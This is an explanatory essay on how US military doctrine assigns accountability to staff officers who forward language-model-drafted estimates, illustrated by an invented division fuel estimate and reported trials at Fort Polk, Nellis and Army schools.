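# Accountability of staff officers for machine-drafted estimates

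## What is a staff estimate, and where does a language model enter its drafting?

A staff estimate is an assessment that officers in a military headquarters prepare for their commander. It covers the situation in their field, what follows from it, and what they recommend. Commanders move troops, fuel and ammunition based on these estimates, and the officers who prepare them must answer for them. Language models can now write much of the text, so a staff officer may send the commander an estimate whose sentences nobody on the staff composed. The question is who answers for that estimate, and whether that person could have discovered that it was wrong. Most public writing on staff work comes from the US Army, and other armed forces divide the work differently in some respects.

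### Commander and staff

A commander is the officer who has legal authority over a unit, makes the decisions and answers for everything the unit does. A staff officer informs, advises and plans for a commander but does not command the unit. Under the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), staff officers work in numbered sections, including G-1 for personnel, G-2 for intelligence, G-3 for operations and G-4 for logistics. The G marks a division or larger headquarters; brigades and battalions use S. A chief of staff, called the executive officer in smaller units, directs all the sections and usually sees their products before the commander does.

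Staffs exist because one person cannot keep track of everything a commander needs to know. A division has ten thousand soldiers or more, and its commander may need to know how many tanks run, which bridges will carry them and where the enemy's artillery is. Some divisions are authorized to have more than 580 headquarters staff, according to *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on how divisions plan in large-scale combat operations (LSCO). The U.S. Army's *The Operations Process* (2022) says that competent commanders visit their units as often as they can, partly because subordinates often understand the local situation better. But a commander who spends the afternoon with one brigade learns little about how much fuel the others have.

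### The running estimate

For most of the picture the commander therefore depends on running estimates. A running estimate is a staff section's continuously updated assessment of its field, with conclusions and recommendations. It has to settle whether the present operation is going as the commander intended, and whether the section's field can support the operations that come next. Older manuals also described a separate "estimate of the situation"; by 2014, as War Room, the Army War College's online journal, recounts, the Army's staff manual relied on running estimates alone. Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, take the usual contents from the Army's planning manual:

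- facts
- assumptions, which the staff treats as true for planning until it can confirm or drop them
- the status of friendly forces: where subordinate units are, what they are doing and how strong they are, down to two levels below
- enemy activities and capabilities
- civil considerations, such as refugees on a supply road
- conclusions and recommendations, with the risk attached to them

Villanueva and colleagues think that the last item matters most and that staffs neglect it. Officers brief percentages and quantities, they say, and the commander leaves without what a decision requires. They recommend putting conclusions first and keeping the data in reserve. If the facts are two, four and three, the commander should hear "nine," and the officer should be ready to show the addition on request. This is sensible advice for a busy headquarters, but it means the commander will normally see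 only the total, so someone lower down has to catch any mistake in the numbers behind it.

Estimates also go out of date. *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (The Company Leader, 2022) reports that many staffs put them away after the first round of analysis. Army exercise observers quoted in Small Wars Journal found that the battlefield had often changed by the time the staff's work was used in decision meetings.

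### The seven planning steps

Staffs use running estimates in the military decision-making process, the Army's seven-step method for planning from receipt of a mission to the issue of an order. Much of the process concerns courses of action, which are possible plans for carrying out the mission. Staffs usually develop and compare several.

1. Receipt of mission: the chief of staff sets a timetable, and the sections gather documents and update their estimates.
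2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the higher headquarters wants, what the unit has and what it lacks.
3. Course-of-action development: planners sketch the options.
4. Course-of-action analysis: the staff plays each option through against the enemy.
5. Course-of-action comparison: the staff sets the options side by side.
6. Course-of-action approval: the commander chooses.
7. Orders production: the staff writes the order and sends it out.

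While developing options, planners drop any that fails one of five tests. An option must be feasible with the resources at hand, including fuel, acceptable in cost and risk, suitable to the problem (and legal), distinguishable from the other options, and complete. The staff often analyzes the options in a war game, working through action, reaction and counteraction and recording what each turn requires. It then compares them using criteria that each have a unit of measure and a benchmark, such as fewer than 136 casualties. The chief of staff normally proposes the criteria and their weights, and the commander adjusts them. The Army wants the criteria settled before the analysis begins, to remove one source of bias.

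The staff does all of this under time pressure. A headquarters usually keeps a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates, so with 36 hours until an attack, a division staff has twelve. For a moderately trained staff, the U.S. Army's guide allows 30 to 45 minutes to set up a war game, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. War-gaming three courses of action for four turns each would therefore take seven and a half to nine of the twelve hours. Harrell reports that in most of the large exercises the Army's training observers watch, divisions do not conduct the analysis step at all. A tool that drafts in minutes would understandably appeal to them.

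### A fuel estimate on its way to the commander

An invented division with two armored brigades and one Stryker brigade (infantry in wheeled armored vehicles) is about to attack for three days. A captain in the G-4 section drafts the fuel estimate. The U.S. Army's guide, using historical data, puts average consumption at 117,708 gallons a day for an armored brigade and 39,224 for a Stryker brigade. The three brigades together need 274,640 gallons a day, not counting helicopters and everything else outside the brigades. The division has one truck company to carry the fuel, with 60 vehicles that each pull a 5,000-gallon trailer. The company can carry 300,000 gallons a day if it makes one long round trip daily. The captain concludes that fuel supports the attack, with about 25,000 gallons a day to spare.

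The company can lift 300,000 gallons, however, only if every truck runs. The Army's standard planning factor is 75 percent availability, with 87 percent for an all-out effort of less than 30 days. At 75 percent, the company lifts 225,000 gallons and the division falls 49,640 short every day, about ten hours of fuel for one armored brigade. Even at 87 percent, it falls 13,640 short. Accounting for availability therefore changes the answer from yes to no, but a drafter can easily leave it out, and the sentence "the truck company can lift 300,000 gallons" looks fine without it.

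An estimate depends on judgment even when its inputs are right. An Army guide teaches officers to write down a fact, what it implies, and what to do about it. In its example, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand, which implies that it can maneuver for only another 24 hours. The staff should therefore request 400,000 more gallons and set a limit on the advance in case the fuel does not come. By the averages in the same guide, however, an armored brigade would take about 41 hours to burn 200,000 gallons. Both figures could be right, because an M1 tank uses 17.3 gallons an hour idling and 56.6 driving cross-country, and the Army offers the averages only as a starting point. Anyone who checks the estimate therefore has to know what level of activity the drafter assumed.

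The captain's draft goes to the section chief, the G-4, who may question it before sending it to the chief of staff. Each of these steps is forwarding, which means passing a product up the staff or to the commander as one's own work or one's section's. The chief of staff weighs the draft against what the other sections have sent (the engineers may doubt that a bridge will carry loaded tankers) and lets it go forward to the commander's briefing. By then the estimate may have shrunk to one line: "Fuel supports the attack at moderate risk." The commander chooses a course of action partly based on that line.

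Lines from the estimate also go into the order itself. Small cells of planners assemble a division's orders. Harrell counts nine authorized posts for long-range plans and five for the next fight. He describes a habit of dropping files into a shared folder, from which one planner compiles the order, fills in some blanks and publishes it. Harrell wants the G-3, whose name is on these orders, to review each one before it goes out. Without that review, a fuel figure can reach the brigades without being checked again by anyone who knows about fuel.

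### Where a language model can enter

In its most limited use, a model extracts the fuel on hand from the brigades' overnight reports, which arrive in different formats. The captain can check each figure against its report if there is time. A model can also do the arithmetic. Current systems usually get such sums right, often by running a short program. The greater risk is a wrong input, such as the assumption that a truck company is at full strength.

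The model can then write the conclusion that fuel supports the attack through the third day. It can also recommend one course of action over another on fuel grounds, or draft the courses of action themselves. The Army has a G-4 to make these judgments, and the captain has no single report to check them against.

A model with access to the units' reports could automatically rewrite the estimate every hour. This would partly address the complaint about stale estimates, but a captain would no longer read each draft and decide to send it. If the fuel conclusion changed from "short" to "sufficient" at three in the morning and the commander acted on it at four, it would not be clear that any officer had forwarded the new estimate.

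A machine draft is an estimate, course-of-action analysis or order whose text a language model largely produced. If a captain gives a model the reports and sends on what it writes, the result is a machine draft. Using a model only to correct punctuation does not make a document one. Cases in between are harder to classify. Model-written paragraphs around an officer's own numbers probably count, though the officer may not think of them that way.

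A machine draft needs a different kind of reading because of how a language model produces text. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, from which it learns which words tend to follow which. Given an instruction and some documents, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training makes the model follow instructions and answer accurately more often, and connecting it to the right documents helps a good deal. Still, the model generates false sentences by the same procedure as true ones, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the draft matches the fuel actually in the trailers. "Fuel supports the attack for 72 hours" reads just as well if the fuel will last only 48. A tired captain's mistakes often leave traces, such as a gap or a clumsy hedge, but the model's mistakes can appear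 in the same even staff prose as the correct lines around them. If the captain asks for the reasoning, the model generates the explanation in the same way.

Review of the draft may be substantive or nominal. A substantive review is a check by someone with the time, knowledge, sources and authority to find errors and stop the product. A G-4 does this kind of review if he or she asks what availability rate lies behind the 300,000 gallons and can hold the estimate back until the captain finds out. A nominal review is a recorded approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the product was right. The reviewer initials the page in either case, so the initials don't show which kind of review took place. The temptation to approve work without checking it existed before language models, and the U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook for commanders and staffs, includes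 a reminder that planning is not merely a "check the box" exercise. Using a machine adds the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the attack stalls on the second day because the trucks cannot keep up. Someone who asks who was responsible may mean any of four things.

- **Who had the task?** The captain had the job of drafting the estimate and the G-4 the job of advising on logistics. Both were responsible in this sense before anything went wrong.
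- **Who or what caused the result?** The missing condition did, along with the model that left it out, the officers who passed the draft on and the commander who ordered the attack. A language model can be a cause in the way a broken fuel gauge can.
- **Who has to answer for it?** This is accountability, the duty to answer to a superior for work and to bear consequences if it was done badly. The consequence may be a poor evaluation or the loss of a post. In Army doctrine the commander "alone is responsible for what the command does or fails to do," which leaves open what the staff owes the commander.
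- **Whom can the law punish?** This is liability, exposure to punishment or another legal sanction. An officer can owe the chief of staff an explanation for a bad estimate without having committed any offense.

The answers can differ for the same officer. A captain who forwards a machine draft unread may, by luck, cause no harm, but has still done the task badly. Another captain checks every figure against the reports and misses an error because the brigade's own report was wrong. That captain helped cause the failure and will have to explain it to the G-4, but it is hard to see what a punishment would be for.

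## What does military doctrine hold a staff officer answerable for?

If an attack stalls on its second day because the trucks cannot keep up, the division commander has to explain the delay to the corps commander, and the G-4 has to explain the fuel estimate to the chief of staff. American doctrine, which the armed forces set out in their manuals, expects both explanations. The commander is responsible for everything, but the staff officer still has to answer for the estimate. The Army established this long before machines could draft estimates, and it still applies to an officer who forwards a machine draft.

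### Duties owed to different people

The U.S. Army's 1997 Field Manual 101-5, *Staff Organization and Operations*, states that the commander "is responsible for all that his staff does or fails to do" and cannot delegate that responsibility. It made the heads of the main staff sections, such as the G-4, directly accountable to the chief of staff. They had to give the commander timely and accurate recommendations, compare all the feasible alternatives using the best information available, and candidly present the advantages and disadvantages of each. Any officer preparing a paper for a superior was to prepare it "as if he were going to sign it or brief it himself." The Army wanted a single officer to be responsible for preparing and publishing each plan or order, with other sections supplying their parts.

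These duties are compatible because officers owe them to different people. In the 1997 manual, a commander's accountability means having to answer to a superior, and ultimately to the American people. The 1940 edition makes the upward direction clearer, saying that the commander "alone is responsible to his superior" for what the unit does. Meyer (2018), an Army colonel, quotes it in *Army Staff Doctrine Development toward Mission Command*, a monograph comparing nearly thirty manuals. A corps commander can therefore hold a division commander responsible without finding out which captain built the fuel estimate, or which program wrote it. The division commander remains free to ask the division's staff.

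The U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2025), a regulation that carries more weight than a field manual, sets out the same arrangement. Commanders "subdivide responsibility and authority" and assign portions of both to subordinate commanders and staff members. They may hold these subordinates responsible for their actions, but they keep overall responsibility themselves. Delegation therefore makes the subordinate answerable without relieving the commander. Small Wars Journal's *Commandership*, an essay on what sets command apart from other officers' work, likewise holds that a commander can delegate authority but not accountability.

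US Navy regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) similarly make the chief of staff responsible, under the commander, for supervising and coordinating the staff's work. A commanding officer who delegates the details likewise stays responsible for the whole command.

The commander had a good deal of control over how the line "Fuel supports the attack at moderate risk" was produced, which makes it less harsh to hold the commander responsible for a mistake that nobody could have seen in the line itself. The 1997 manual obliges commanders to train their staffs and to give them guidance, resources and support. A commander who allows the G-4 section ten minutes and a language model to produce an estimate has made a decision about its quality, and is partly to blame if the estimate is bad.

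Accountability is weaker for the staff. The sentence in the regulation permits commanders to hold subordinates responsible but does not require them to trace an error to a particular officer. If the commander accepts the blame from corps and doesn't pursue the error, the captain may never hear about the missing availability rate. Whether a staff officer answers for an estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the chief of staff asks about it.

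The 1997 manual also exempted the staff from accountability for areas the commander decided to control personally. Suppose a division commander bypasses the G-4 and gets fuel forecasts by questioning a model directly. Asking one question would hardly amount to taking over logistics, but relying on such forecasts every day would come closer, and the G-4 could fairly object to answering for numbers the section never saw. The manual required someone to tell the chief of staff when a staff officer gave the commander a recommendation directly, but a forecast on the commander's own screen prompts no such report.

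### What survives in later manuals

The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), known as FM 6-0, stayed in force with minor changes until May 2022. It kept the rule about the commander almost word for word but made more changes to the wording about the staff officer.

| Subject | 1997 manual | 2014 manual |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's responsibility | Covers all the staff does or fails to do; the commander cannot delegate it | The same |
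| Quality of the work | "Timely and accurate recommendations" | "Timely and relevant information and analysis" |
| Knowledge | Know the correct answer instead of guessing | Be expert in one's field; judge whether a conclusion has adequate justification |
| Candor | Present the alternatives candidly and objectively | Give "honest, independent thoughts and recommendations" |
| Signing or briefing | Prepare the paper as if one were going to do either | Absent from the description of a good staff officer |
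| Ownership | One officer prepares and publishes each plan or order | A list matches each attachment to an order with a responsible staff officer |

Without the rule about signing or briefing, staff officers lose a practical way to check a finished draft, which was to imagine standing up and defending it. The 2014 description of a good staff officer lists nine qualities, including initiative, flexibility and cooperativeness, but an officer could have all nine without feeling personally responsible for any particular page.

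The newer wording has advantages for a staff officer reviewing a machine draft. In 2014 the U.S. Army wrote that staff officers must decide whether there is adequate justification to accept a conclusion as true. A G-4 reading a fluent paragraph about fuel faces nearly the same decision. The word "independent" also matters more than it used to. If the logistics and operations sections both consult the same model, the commander may take their agreement as confirmation, although both opinions came from one source.

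By Meyer's account, the 1950 edition of the staff manual was the first to give the staff a role distinct from the commander's, and the 1968 edition listed reducing the chances for error among the staff's purposes. From the 1980s, he says, the manuals gradually returned their focus to the commander, which reduced the staff officer's role and left the staff with a task but no method for doing it. Meyer links this change to poor performance in training. In fiscal year 2016, 98 of the 302 observations that the Army's combat training centers marked for improvement concerned the process staffs use to plan and control operations.

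Those figures show that staffs struggle, but short training time or frequent personnel changes could produce the same result. The complaint also fits some manuals better than others. The 1997 edition, for example, lists sixteen duties common to all staff officers. Still, vague doctrine makes accountability harder to enforce, because a chief of staff cannot easily fault a captain for skipping a check that no manual describes.

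In 2022 the Army moved running estimates, the planning process and the formats for orders from FM 6-0 into a new planning manual, FM 5-0, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. An older warning about estimates has lasted through the revisions. In 1997 the Army cautioned that officers who fail to make or update their estimates may cause errors or omissions in a course of action. A December 2025 Small Wars Journal article quotes a later, sterner version, which warns of "flawed plans or bad decisions."

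The commander's responsibility also remains in place. The U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026) replaced the 2025 edition in April 2026. Its summary lists two changes, the incorporation of a directive on eliminating requirements and a new name for the Army's training command. Neither affects the paragraph on what commanders answer for, and neither concerns AI. The 1997 manual called for staff officers to be proficient in word processing and electronic mail, and the rules for generative AI are in separate documents. Under the staff doctrine described here, a machine draft is a staff product, and the officer who forwards it has the same duties to the commander as before.

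### Does the estimate have to be right?

Some of the 1997 language is strict. The commander expects a staff officer to "know, not guess at, the correct answer," and the officer must make sure the commander has correct information. Taken literally, this would make every wrong estimate a breach of duty.

The manual is best read as requiring staff officers to be accurate about what they could have found out in the time they had, and candid about the rest. It does not require them always to have the correct answer, because it also requires the moral courage to admit when one does not know, which an officer who was always correct would never need. It calls for the best information available, which may be poor. The 2014 manual goes a little further and ranks incomplete information sent early above complete information sent too late. A forecast depends partly on what the enemy does, so the Army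 can demand careful work but cannot demand that the forecast prove correct.

In the fuel estimate, the planning factor of 75 percent truck availability comes from the Army's own guidance, so a G-4 who approves an estimate of 300,000 gallons a day has missed something knowable. The tanks' fuel use on the third day is a forecast, so the G-4 can fairly be asked only whether the assumed level of activity was reasonable and whether the commander was told about it. If a brigade reported fuel it did not have, the G-4's responsibility depends on whether anything in the report should have made the section suspicious. None of these passages specifies how much error the Army will forgive, so the superior who asks for the explanation must decide.

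Under the 1997 standard's wording about guessing, a staff officer can be at fault for forwarding a machine draft that proves accurate. Suppose a captain forwards a draft saying that fuel will last 72 hours, checks nothing, and the fuel lasts 72 hours. The captain still guessed, even if the figure was well founded, because the captain did not know whether it was. Under a standard based only on results, the captain would have done nothing wrong. The Army's older wording has good reason to treat this as a failure, since the captain will presumably forward the next draft unchecked too.

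When a section chief says "we assess that fuel supports the attack," the commander takes it to mean that somebody in the section has thought about it. If a model wrote the sentence and nobody in the section formed a view, the commander is wrong to believe this, even if the statement about fuel is true. The duty of candor in the 1997 manual covers the alternatives and their drawbacks. It does not cover who or what wrote the paper, because in 1997 there was little reason to ask. Reading it to include the fact that nobody has checked a figure would be a small step. That fact affects how much weight the commander should put on the estimate, probably more than the model's involvement does.

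The U.S. Army warned staff officers in 1997 that a five-minute answer for the commander may take ten hours of staff work. It told them not to resent this, partly because the research gave them experience they could rely on in a crisis. A language model can produce the answer without that work. Much of the work was drudgery, but some of it taught captains what a normal fuel estimate looks like. A captain who knows this may question an estimate of 300,000 gallons and wonder which trucks are in the repair shop.

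### Completed staff work

American officers often refer to a different text when they discuss what a staff owes its chief. Lerch (1942), in *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, set out working rules for one office, that of the Army's Provost Marshal General, who oversaw the military police. The Army and Navy Journal printed the memorandum on January 29, 1942, and military and civilian organizations have copied it since then, not always carefully. Simson Garfinkel's *Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, a copy on a personal website, has slightly different wording and omits Lerch's name and the date.

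Lerch used "completed staff work" to mean studying a problem and presenting a solution worked out so fully that the chief only has to approve or disapprove it. The staff officer must settle the details without consulting the chief, however perplexing they are, but is welcome to consult other staff officers. The officer should "study, write, restudy and rewrite" until one proposed action remains, the best of those considered. The result is usually a single document that is ready for the chief's signature and has no accompanying comment. Lerch conceded that this makes more work for the staff officer but thought it right because it gives the chief more freedom.

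The memorandum's final test is whether the officer, as the chief, would be willing to sign the paper and stake his or her "professional reputation on its being right." If not, the work is incomplete and the officer must take it back. The 1997 manual's rule about signing or briefing expresses much the same idea, and the manual also calls for recommendations that need only the commander's yes or no.

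Lerch's test does not depend on who wrote the paper. A G-4 who signs off on a captain's estimate did not write it, and staffs have always relied on papers that several people worked on. The test therefore applies as worded to a machine draft, and an officer who would not stake a reputation on the draft should not forward it.

The test measures an officer's willingness to sign a paper, which used to imply knowledge of its contents. Lerch could assume that an officer holding a finished paper had done the studying and rewriting that produced it. By the time the captain asked, "Would I sign this?", the captain knew which numbers were reliable and which were uncertain. A language model produces the finished paper before the captain has done that work. The test still catches an officer who has doubts, but a captain who reads two clean pages and finds nothing wrong can be sincerely willing to sign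 without having looked hard enough to have doubts.

Other parts of the memorandum make this worse. Lerch wanted papers without long explanations, so the chief sees only the conclusion and cannot tell how much study went into it. Lerch also discouraged questions to the chief, reasoning that an officer who has to ask does not know the job. A captain who is unsure what availability rate the model assumed could take that as a reason to keep quiet. But the memorandum does allow the captain to ask the transportation officer how many trucks are running. The 1997 manual is more lenient about ignorance, provided the officer admits it.

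The memorandum suggests a better version of the test for papers that the officer did not write. Lerch says that a chief who wants comment or explanation will ask for it, and an officer can prepare for that. Before forwarding the fuel estimate, the captain could try to explain aloud, without opening the model again, where the 300,000 gallons came from, what the brigades are doing on the second day, and what would change the answer from yes to no. A captain who cannot do this has no good grounds for staking a reputation on the paper. The 1997 manual's mention of briefing is more useful here than its mention of signing, because officers can sign a paper they do not understand more easily than they can answer a commander's questions about it.

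Lerch's ideal of a single document ready for signature is also hard to reconcile with the duty to present alternatives. Such a document suits a routine policy letter, but a commander choosing between courses of action needs to see what the staff rejected and why. The 1997 manual also warned officers not to let the way they develop options bias the criteria for comparing them. A model can write up three options as easily as one, but the officer who presents them as alternatives still has to know whether the two rejected options were ever serious.

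### The German chief of staff

Unlike the U.S. Army, the Prussian army and later the German army made the chief of staff of a large formation share responsibility for the commander's decisions. The partnership between Blücher, who commanded the Prussian army at Waterloo, and his chief of staff, Gneisenau, became the model. The commander made the final decision, but the chief had a recognized duty to argue and, if overruled, could have his objection recorded before carrying out the decision. General Staff officers also had their own professional channel to the Chief of the General Staff, so a chief of staff's standing did not depend entirely on his commander. Under Hitler, on the eve of the Second World War, the German army made the commander solely responsible.

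An American chief of staff has never had that position. The U.S. Army's 2014 manual tells commanders to insist on frank dialogue, and it tells staff officers to support a decision even when it differs from their recommendation. The disagreement ends when the commander decides, and the manual's account of staff relationships does not provide for a written record of it. Meyer wants the staff to have a clearer role of its own, borrowed from business management, where the leader sets the direction and the manager runs the system that gets there, but does not propose dividing the responsibility for decisions.

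The German practice would be of limited help with a machine-drafted estimate. It held the chief of staff responsible for the decision, whereas the availability rate was left out of the fuel estimate several levels below him. A chief who never learned of the omission would have shared the blame for the attack without having had grounds to object. Recorded dissent is the more useful part. If the engineers doubted the bridge, or the G-4 thought the draft's fuel figure too high and lost the argument, a dated note would later show that someone had read the estimate closely enough to disagree with it. But the lack of a note would prove very little, since an officer who wrote none might have agreed with the estimate or never read it.

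## How do headquarters use language models for staff work, and how good are the drafts?

The American armed forces have given most of their workforce access to language models. Public evidence on how well the models draft estimates is limited to one training rotation, a series of Air Force trials, some classroom exercises and wargames, and one large test of the models themselves. Models now quickly extract stated facts from long documents and put officers' decisions into the proper format. They are weaker at working out what the facts imply, and their drafts still contain plausible but incorrect details.

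### Who has the tools

In 2025, fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's 3 million people used any form of AI in their jobs, according to a senior official quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial language models on government computers, beginning with Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to start using it immediately. The site reached 1.5 million users in six months (Nichols 2026, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*), but that figure does not show how often people use it or what they use it for.

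The early uses were mostly office work. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, service members said that they or their colleagues used GenAI.mil for award nominations, emails, memos, performance reviews and some order writing. A reservist who used it to draft 60-day training plans found them adequate, but they lacked doctrinal terms and contained some generic filler. Users had received no formal training. One defense official complained that the Google tool drew on stored web pages by default, and that the average user would not know to look for the setting that turns this off. A fuel estimate drafted this way could use a consumption rate from an outdated manual.

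Two later products do work closer to that of a staff. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. The system continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. In August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, to GenAI.mil for document-heavy planning and logistics work.

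Neither launch shows that a particular headquarters now drafts its running estimates this way. Richards and Arrington recommend starting with the running estimate and want the Pentagon to pick one headquarters for a pilot, which suggests that the practice is not yet established. GenAI.mil has 1.5 million users, so some logistics officer has very likely used it to summarize fuel reports. The public record confirms wide office use and some order writing, but its evidence on estimates comes mainly from exercises.

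### Three orders at Fort Polk

The fullest account of a staff writing with language models comes from the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where the Army tests its brigades. Three captains on the staff of a 101st Airborne Division brigade described their rotation there in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each and still left two-thirds of the available time to its subordinate units. The captains write that most brigades are considerably slower under the pressure of a rotation, but they give no figures.

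In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, and the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A transcription tool recorded the discussion, and thirty minutes later another tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's format.

The plans officer had worked out the operation before the model wrote the draft, as Lerch assumed the drafter of a paper would, so he could compare the draft with his own plan. An officer who gives a model raw reports and asks for an estimate has no earlier version to compare it with.

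The staff used the tools in four other ways:

- One tool listed the tasks, limits and deadlines in the division's order. The brigade sent its battalions a warning order, which gives early notice of a mission, within an hour.
- A separate tool drafted the mission analysis. Officers then checked the essential tasks and judged the assumptions and risks themselves.
- Once officers had settled the plan, a tool drafted its timelines and tables and helped keep them consistent as the plan changed.
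- The executive officer had a tool generate hard questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

The officers developed the courses of action themselves, at the map with the commander. They also kept the commander's intent, the choice of the decisive operation, the authorization of fires, the acceptance of risk and the signing of orders. None of the five uses was a running estimate, although mission analysis relies on many of the same facts and assumptions.

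The captains considered polished but false text the most dangerous problem. The tools got unit designations wrong and inverted phase lines, which are map lines that a headquarters uses to coordinate movement. They also invented names, not in the original order, for control measures, which are the boundaries, checkpoints and similar markings that keep units from colliding. Their calculations of unit travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. In the fuel estimate, an error of that size on each leg could decide whether the tankers complete their one round trip a day.

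Section chiefs caught these errors, and the captains credit their training and discipline. But all four kinds of error contradict something a section chief can look up, such as the division's order, the map or a table of march speeds. A missing truck-availability rate is harder to notice because it doesn't contradict anything on the page. The list may therefore reflect which errors are easiest to catch as much as which errors the tools made.

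The captains do not say how many errors they caught and cannot know how many they missed, so their account gives no error rate. It is good evidence, though, that such errors occur in real staff work and that a disciplined staff can still publish quickly. The captains were reporting on their own unit's project, and one of them was the brigade's innovation officer. The tools ran on an unclassified network with a steady connection, and the captains doubt that all the tools would work in combat.

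### The Air Force sprints at Nellis

Since April 2025, the Air Force's battle laboratory at Nellis Air Force Base has run two-week trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a team of military programmers build software for a narrow part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during an operation. Military crews then solve problems with and without the software. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the first sprint dealt with identifying possible actions against something on the battlefield, the second with matching weapons to targets, and the third with whole courses of action.

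Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the Air Force's report on the third sprint, held in September 2025. The software generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid." People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard. These plans were narrower than an Army division's. A crew might plan an airstrike with its refueling and jamming support, or find new bases for aircraft.

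Henley does not say how the options were scored, who rated them, or whether the raters knew which ones came from a machine. The report also omits the number of options rated and the results of the other tools. Richards and Arrington explain that "viable" essentially means a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the forces available. If that is right, the score covers roughly the first of the Army's five tests for a course of action, feasibility, so a plan could be rated viable and still be a poor choice.

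The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, described further limits when interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Both sides received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, but the company behind the 97 percent tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the narrative documents so that its software could use them. The organizers deliberately put the human participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One relatively junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The 48 percent score therefore probably understates what experienced planners would achieve on familiar problems.

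Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. Neither the Air Force report nor the interview identifies the winning software. It may have used a language model only in part or not at all, so the 97 percent figure is uncertain evidence about the machine drafts a G-4 section would produce.

The earlier sprints had less impressive results. In the first, decisions came seven times faster and machine errors were "on par with human error," according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making*. In the second, in July 2025, the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the crews produced three in 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, told The War Zone that the machine's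 options were not all viable. His example was matching a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. According to Breaking Defense (2025), he called such errors subtle rather than blatant.

The Department of War's official account of that second sprint, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were 70 percent valid, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need 100 hours to read 6,000 of them.

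Henley reports that the organizers added weather by hand, as airfield closures and delays, because the simulation could not fully include it. The 97 percent figure from the third sprint is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days.

In May 2026 the Air Force chained the three functions together, using a different company's tool for each. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose crew completed five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. Part of that gain could have come from a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data was still being analyzed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's official report on the following sprint, gives no viability rate either.

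An accuracy rate for the whole chain of tools would be useful, because errors accumulate from one tool to the next. If each of three tools were right 97 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right about 91 percent of the time.

### Classrooms and wargames

Army schools have tried models on work closer to a running estimate. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a class at the Command and General Staff College that had no intelligence officer, so the students used Anthropic's model Claude as a corps intelligence section. They loaded the scenario documents, supplied templates based on Army manuals, and told Claude to cite its sources and to ask when information was missing. The instructors then fed in 40 reports of enemy activity. After each one, Claude updated its assessment of which of five plans the enemy was following.

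By the end, Claude put the probability of an envelopment at 60 to 65 percent and that of an attack along another route at 30 to 35 percent. The students thought it had given too little weight to the bridging equipment on that second route. Claude's report listed the equipment first among the evidence for the second plan, so they disagreed about what the equipment implied. Noll and McConnell do not report which plan turned out to be correct. The exercise shows that a model can keep a usable running assessment across dozens of reports, but not how accurate the assessment was.

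In another exercise at the college, 61 students acted as a division staff while a model helped play the corps headquarters above them. One medical service officer with limited targeting experience ran the corps cell. Intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, averaged 20 pages, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026). Thad Weist, the instructor who wrote the article, welcomes the added depth but warns of plausible errors and of products that are long and shallow. The article does not report any scoring of the longer summaries, so it is unclear whether they were deep or shallow.

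Weist also had the model's summaries fed back into it. By the third day it was forecasting the enemy's movements five days ahead, which he credits to the feedback. The feedback could also carry an early mistake into every later summary.

A mistake much like the one in the fuel estimate occurred during a wargame at the Army War College in July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf, who describe the game in *AI Command and Staff* (2026), watched a team consult Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan recommended a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team built on it for thirty minutes before noticing, and even then one member objected that "the machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

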